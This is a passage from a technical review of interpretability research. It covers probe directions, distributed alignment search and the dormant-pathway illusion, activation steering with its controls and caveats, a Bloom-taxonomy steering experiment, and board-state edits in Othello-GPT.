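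The trade-off may not be a fixed limit. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method, HDMI, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and higher reliability than AlterRep and FGSM on all but one of its test suites. These results rely on the same kind of probe-based measure, so the same doubt applies to them.

For the Bloom levels, Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes, which reach 90% accuracy, could supply the directions. Validation probes would then have to show that the level has changed while the question's topic, length and main verb have not. The verb is the hardest of these to separate from the level because it so often indicates the level. Canby and colleagues faced the same problem with their two nouns, and trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. A Bloom dataset would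 need many questions like "List three ways to redesign this experiment", where the verb suggests a different level from the question's actual one.

### Learned directions and dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction to swap along by gradient descent instead of taking it from a probe. Researchers state a hypothesis, such as that the model keeps a yes-or-no variable at a particular location. They then adjust the direction until swapping the coordinate along it between two runs changes the output the way changing that variable would. This is called a learned alignment because it aligns a variable in the hypothesis with a direction in the model.

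A probe finds a direction that correlates with the property, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one that changes the output. However, the model may not normally use the direction that DAS finds. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the output as expected by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that plays no part in normal runs.

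A network with three coordinates illustrates their argument. The input x is +1 or −1, the state is (x, x, 0), and the output is the first coordinate plus twice the third. The output therefore always equals x, and x affects it only through the first coordinate. The second coordinate varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The third is dormant, which means that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. The table shows what happens when values from a run with x = −1 replace those in a run with x = 1.

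| What the patch replaces | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Second and third coordinates | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Only the direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The direction in the last row combines the unread coordinate with the dormant one. The two runs differ on the unread coordinate, and the patch turns that difference into a value on the dormant coordinate, which changes the output. Patching both coordinates in full has no effect, but patching only this combined direction changes the output as much as patching the coordinate the network uses.

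Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. The model relies partly on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the list of names. Using DAS, they found a direction for this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which is outside the circuit Wang and colleagues had identified. Patching the MLP's entire activation raised the correct name's logit lead by about 0.4, but patching only the learned direction lowered it by about 1.3.

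The MLP's output matrix maps roughly half of this direction to zero, so that half could not affect the rest of the model. But it carried most of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Patching only the other half shrank the effect by a factor of 3.3. That is hard to explain if the MLP normally passes on the signal, because dropping a half with no influence should then have changed little. Patching also worked along directions found in MLPs with random weights, which can't have learned anything about names.

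DAS also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that passed further checks. Swapping along it reversed about 80% of the model's predictions. The direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the difference between the class averages, and path patching showed that its effect ran mostly through the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject subspace patching, but they argue that a change in the output is not enough without additional evidence about how the patch produced it.

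A probe direction is less exposed to this illusion than a learned alignment. Probe training rewards only decoding, so it gives no reason to weight a coordinate that never varies. In the example, a regularised probe would weight the first two coordinates equally, and swapping along (1, 1, 0) gives (−1, −1, 0), the state of the other run. DAS searches for whatever changes the output, so it can favour the dormant coordinate, which has twice the influence of the one the network uses.

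### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it too. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

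The three-coordinate network shows how the first objection can arise. The direction (1, 0, 0), which seemed to be the right one, is the sum of two others:

(1, 0, 0) = (2, 1, −1)/3 + (1, −1, 1)/3

The coordinate along (2, 1, −1) varies with x, but moving the state in that direction doesn't change the output, because 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The coordinate along (1, −1, 1) is always x − x = 0, but moving the state along it changes the output. The right direction, (1, 0, 0), therefore also splits into an unread part and a dormant part, so the algebra alone doesn't show that it is genuine and that (0, 1, 1) is an illusion.

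The distinction between them depends on a view about which parts of the network are natural units. In GPT-2, the first coordinate corresponds to a signal from attention heads, and the other two correspond to directions inside one MLP. Makelov and colleagues treat heads and MLPs as separate units because much other research suggests that they have different functions. On that view, the splitting above is artificial because it mixes units, and the patched MLP outputs something it doesn't output in normal runs. Anyone who treated the heads and the MLP as one unit couldn't make this argument.

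The dispute is therefore partly about how to divide up a model, which no patching result can settle alone. It matters less for the definition of use here, which concerns normal operation. A swap that works only by giving a later component an input it never receives in ordinary runs doesn't show that the model relies on the property in those runs. Researchers can check this directly by comparing the patched component's output with its output on real inputs. They can also compare the swap with a patch of the whole state. If swapping along the Bloom direction changes the answer to a question but patching the whole state doesn't, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation, although two effects that cancel in the whole-state patch could produce the same result.

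### A truth probe split into features

When a probe direction affects the output, only part of that direction may be responsible. Tiwari and colleagues examined this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In each prompt, they gave the model a factual statement and told it to answer deceptively, choosing "True" or "False". They studied the probe at layer 20 on the last token of the prompt, where its AUROC was 0.98.

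A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features gave them a way to split up the probe's score. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and w is the probe's weight vector, then

w · h ≈ the sum of fᵢ (w · dᵢ) over all features

The researchers ranked the features by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature's activation. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give between two and three. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each fᵢdᵢ from the state. Removing features high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. All the outputs were still "True" or "False".

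Removing more features increased the shared set's effect, up to 27% with 54 features. The gap between the sets was smaller in a stricter test that ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. In that test, ablating 28 shared features changed 12.2% of answers, while ablating 28 probe-only features changed 8.5%.

Another comparison repeated the ablations with five random seeds. It included a set of 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both activation and alignment.

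| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

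The direction therefore has a causal effect on the output. The features that produce the probe's score also account for nearly all of this effect, although the researchers chose them without any information about the model's output. However, the probe's weights don't show which features are important. The size of the change doesn't explain this failure, since the 16 most aligned features made up 13.9% of the state's length and the shared ones only 5.7%.

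It is less clear that the model uses the direction to represent truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller imbalance. Subtracting active features also pushes the score one way instead of neutralising it, so the result could reflect a general inclination to answer "True". Swapping the coordinate between a true and a false statement would be a better test, because it should change answers in both directions.

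### Probe directions in a puzzle solver

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that removing probe directions had almost no effect. They studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network built from transformer layers that solves grid puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. It is not a language model. On Sudoku, linear probes at the last step were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a cell's digit broke a row, column or box constraint.

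Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 points. Projecting out the probe directions had only a small effect, comparable to that of projecting out random directions. A direction chosen at random from 512 dimensions usually contains very little of the state, so this similarity suggests that the probe directions matter little.

The model may still use the constraints despite this result. Probes trained for the same constraint with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Projecting out one probe's direction leaves about 70% of the other's length, so the second probe might well still work on the altered state. The model also updates its states many times, so it could derive a removed property again. Testing whether the constraint can still be decoded after the projection, and again at the next step,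 would show whether either happened.

Some of the properties may not have been decodable in the first place, and removing a direction that barely predicts a property is weak evidence about whether the model uses it. A probe for whether a cell was correct reached 82.5% accuracy, but the model fills about 82% of cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well. On mazes, a probe on the low-level state was 92.1% accurate at predicting whether the model had drawn a valid path, but 92.4% of the paths were valid. The constraint probes could have the same weakness, because most cells in a largely correct grid break no constraint.

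Rodrigues and Kang also removed sparse autoencoder features, which did more damage than removing probe directions. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. A simpler explanation is that both drops come mostly from the autoencoder's own errors. Their procedure replaces the entire state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and 1,799 of the 2,048 features in the Sudoku dictionary were never active or were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random sets were drawn from the whole dictionary, removing them would usually have barely changed the reconstruction. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting only the chosen features from the original state.

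## Adding the decoded direction during generation

Steering also changes a state along a decoded direction, but by an amount the researcher chooses, and usually throughout a whole answer:

h steered = h + αv

Here v is a direction, such as a probe's weight vector or the difference between two class averages, and α scales it. Researchers typically add αv at one layer, at the end of the prompt and at every generated token.

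If the text changes as predicted, the model can respond to the direction. The model may still not use the direction in ordinary runs, where v · h may never reach the values that a large α produces.

Steering can also work by directly raising the logits of particular words. Adding αv to the final state raises each token's logit by α times the dot product of v with that token's unembedding vector (ignoring normalisation). If v points towards the unembedding vector for "design", the model will write "design" more often, even if no layer used v in its computation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well concepts can be read from intermediate states by applying the unembedding to them. This measure correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, nonlinear probes could decode factual concepts that the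 unembedding did not reveal at all, and steering there had no effect.

A failure to steer is ambiguous too, because a direction that works well for reading can work poorly for steering. Suppose later layers in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example read only the first channel, which carries the signal. A step of length 1 along the probe direction, (1, 2), moves that channel by 0.45 and the irrelevant second channel by 2.3 of its standard deviations. A step of the same length along the class difference moves the first channel by 1 and does not change the second.

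In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three models. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, steering along them changed the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as steering along the class difference, at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the class difference.

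### Controls

Adding almost any direction changes some outputs, so a steering experiment needs random directions for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models had not given consistently, this raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions.

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as v, but vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched directions by how much they changed next-word predictions on neutral sentences. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of control, along with directions computed from shuffled labels. The learned directions worked substantially better than all three controls.

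The dose should also stay within the natural range. Raj reports it as the length of αv divided by the typical length of the state, which helps compare layers and models. But a dose that is small relative to the state's length can still be a large change along one direction. If a state with 4,096 dimensions varied equally in all of them around zero, its standard deviation along any direction would be 1/64 of its typical length, so a dose of 10% of that length would be 6.4 standard deviations. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so researchers should compare the dose with the measured spread of v · h.

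Another check is whether the steered model still writes fluently and keeps its other abilities. Raj selected steering strengths for seven behaviours in four models, with a maximum allowed loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks. On new data, only 37.5% of the selected settings still changed the behaviour and met the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% at the 3-point limit. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the effects carried over unevenly to open-ended text.

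Finally, the experiment needs a measure of the output that doesn't use the probe. Even a direct measure can mislead if it shares a format with the examples used to compute v. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, computed steering vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Steering raised the score of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. They then made A mean "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", and applied the same vectors. Steering still raised the relative score of the old letter by 3.00, but lowered that of the intended meaning by 0.33. On a different dataset, the effect mostly followed the meaning.

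### The Bloom steering experiment

After finding that probes could decode Bloom levels, Raimondi and Gabbrielli used steering to test whether the levels affect generation. For a question at level ℓ, their vector at layer s was

v = average state of *Create* questions − average state of level ℓ questions

Adding αv at layer s of one model raised the level that a probe predicted from the resulting activations. The increase averaged about 1 to 1.5 and was greater with larger α.

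At α = 1, the formula moves the average state of level ℓ exactly onto the average state of *Create*, but Raimondi and Gabbrielli describe the resulting text as close to the unsteered text, with minor elaboration. Clearer changes appeared at α = 3, which moves the average state three times the distance between the two levels' averages. At α = 5, the text began to repeat words.

The shift in the probe's prediction is weak evidence, because a downstream probe can detect the added vector even if nothing else does. If Δu(k) is the change in the write of layer k, the score of a probe w at a later layer p changes by

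α w · v + w · Δu(s+1) + … + w · Δu(p)

The first term comes from the added vector alone, so it grows in proportion to α even if no layer responds to the vector. In the preserving toy network, for example, adding (2, 0) after layer 1 changes the state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). This flips the probe's label at layer 3, although no component has used the added vector.

A shift at layer p therefore shows that the signal propagates that far. Subtracting the first term would show whether the layers in between responded to it, but even if they did, their response might not reach the output. Raimondi and Gabbrielli accept that the shift is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role.

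They also report no random-direction control, so part of the reported shift could come from steering disturbing the probe. Suppose the probe starts out correct and the five lower levels, numbered 0 to 4, count equally. The average predicted level is then 2. If steering scrambled the probe so that it chose among all six levels at random, the average would rise to 2.5. This rise of 0.5 is smaller than the reported shift of 1 to 1.5, so scrambling alone would not explain the full shift.

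The evidence about the generated text consists of selected examples. One unsteered output contains questions about "the key differences between a histogram and a bar graph" and how to choose a scale. After steering at layer 5, the questions are about the graph's key features and how to interpret its data. Raimondi and Gabbrielli see a move towards analysis, but the unsteered questions already include a request to compare, and they list *compare* as a typical verb for the *Analyze* level. A rater might therefore not place the steered text at a higher level than the unsteered text.

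At layer 20, the same strength produced "Also also the graph graph interpretation interpretation is important important". The probe still predicted a higher level, so its prediction can rise even as the text becomes incoherent. The repetition doesn't show that the model ignores the Bloom level at layer 20. The averages are farther apart in deeper layers, so the same α adds a longer vector there, and fewer layers remain to compensate for it. A much smaller α might have had a clearer effect.

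### Scoring the text independently

Raimondi and Gabbrielli did not score the outputs with an automatic classifier because they know of none reliable enough for free-form generated text. They say existing tools for assigning Bloom levels are made for educational questions written by people. That is a fair reason to distrust such a classifier, but human raters could still have judged the text, and the researchers list systematic human evaluation as future work.

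*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment on a network trained on product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was positive. Human raters judged the generated text negative when researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive when they fixed it at 1. These judgements depended only on the text, so they couldn't simply reproduce the change to the neuron.

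Using language models as raters can make it practical to score larger samples of generated text. Gao and colleagues had three language models score 918 generated texts against fixed criteria and used the median score for each text. Two people who did not know which texts were steered then rated 180 of the 918, and a third person settled disagreements. In some cases, the open-ended texts supported a different conclusion from the multiple-choice scores.

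A similar test for Bloom levels could use three versions of each answer: unsteered, steered along the Bloom direction and steered along a control direction. Raters would see them in random order and judge their level, topic and coherence separately. If a rater judged the Bloom-steered answer more demanding in 60% of 200 independent pairs, the result would be almost three standard errors above chance. Raters would need to be told not to base their judgments on single words, since a vector that merely promotes words like "interpret" and "context" could make an answer look more analytical.

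### Near-perfect probes with almost no steering effect

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probing and steering across training in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. For each of the 48 combinations, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task, then added each probe's direction at the layer where it was trained and measured the change in the logit margin of a designated answer. Random directions of equal length served as the control.

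The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations, where its effect was within two standard deviations of that of the random edits. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would pass this threshold by chance, so the single positive result may not reflect a real effect.

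Many of the early failures are also uninformative. At the first few checkpoints, the models' own answer scores often distinguished the correct labels little better than chance, so there was hardly any behaviour for the property to drive. The end of training is a better test:

| Pythia model, end of training | AUROC of the model's own answer score | Steering effect, in standard deviations of random edits | Typical change in logit margin from a random edit |
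|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.968 | −0.56 | 0.012 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.896 | +0.45 | 0.029 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.909 | −0.56 | 0.033 |

The added vectors may have been too small to show an effect. The main results use a vector of length 1, which never changed the logit margin by more than 0.016. In a choice between two answers, that changes a probability by at most 0.4 percentage points. Xun replies to this objection that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested and that the random edits had the same length. Matching the length doesn't resolve the objection, because both kinds of edit would do nothing if they were too small. The flat effect would resolve it if the strengths tested were high enough, but the paper does not list them.

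Xun's own measurements support a better reply. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the state's coordinate along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a dose of 1 was almost half the typical size by the end. For two equally common classes, the average coordinates can differ by at most twice the typical size, or 4.32, so the dose covered at least 23% of the gap. If the answer depended strongly and roughly linearly on this coordinate, the effect of a dose that large should have been easy to see.

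The doses were therefore large enough for their failure to be evidence that the model doesn't normally rely on these directions, at least in the largest model at the end of training. A larger dose might still work. The model could also use the property along the class difference rather than the probe direction, at another layer, or through several copies. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same pattern in a weaker form. A rule set in advance allowed two sizes to count only as weak replication.

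### Results differ between models

A steering result from one model is a poor predictor of results in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals, with a vector. The first adds a function vector, which is a sum of average attention-head outputs, to the state. The second takes the whole state from a prompt with examples, called a task vector, and substitutes it for the state in a prompt without them.

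The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Some models did not respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely among those that did. Da Silva and colleagues could not trace the differences to model architecture. Neither method uses a probe direction, but Gilg and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they steered with preference probes, which strongly affected Gemma but barely affected Qwen. Raimondi and Gabbrielli probed four models in the Bloom experiment but steered only one, so the steering result is weak evidence about the other three.

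Well-separated classes don't reliably predict successful steering either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the distance between positive and negative examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a better predictor is whether the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. These results are compatible because a few large differences can make the average difference large even when most of the differences point in dissimilar directions.

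### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The clearest success is in the board game Othello, where the rules determine what an edit should do. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists alone, taken from random legal games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so changing the colour of one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal.

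Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to decode the board and adjusted the model's activations until the decoded colour of one disc changed. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting missing and wrong moves as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without them.

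Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Adding a probe direction to the state reduced the average number of errors to 0.10, from 2.72 without the edit.

This is much stronger evidence than the Bloom experiment. The measure uses only the model's moves, and general damage to the model is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a different board. The edit also can't have worked just by promoting certain moves directly, because which moves become legal depends on all the other discs. Later layers must have combined the edited disc with the rest of the board.

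An edit to the state may not persist through later layers. Li and colleagues edited the state at the latest move after layer 4 and again after every later layer. They expected a single edit to be less effective because later layers also read the states at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In a game they illustrate, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, and the model stopped reversing the change only after repeated edits.

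Later layers in Othello-GPT can therefore rewrite the board from information the edit did not change. This rewriting is not visible in the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes, which stayed between 99.0% and 99.6% in the second half of the network. How much rewriting happens in normal play is less clear, because an edited disc contradicts the recorded moves and the correction could be a response to that conflict. Nanda and colleagues also needed to edit several layers, which they suggest could be due to information left over from earlier layers or to self-repair.

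Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that editing one layer has some effect, and that changing the states at all positions in that layer might work better. That would test more cleanly where the model uses the board state. Later studies mostly continued to edit multiple layers. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) edits every layer at the latest move, and *MetaOthello* (2026) also edits every layer but warns that this may intervene more than necessary. A Bloom vector added at one layer could have a similarly limited effect, because the words of the question remain available at earlier positions.

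Even in Othello-GPT, a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally works out its moves from the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model also has a shortcut. Editing the model's board representation late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.
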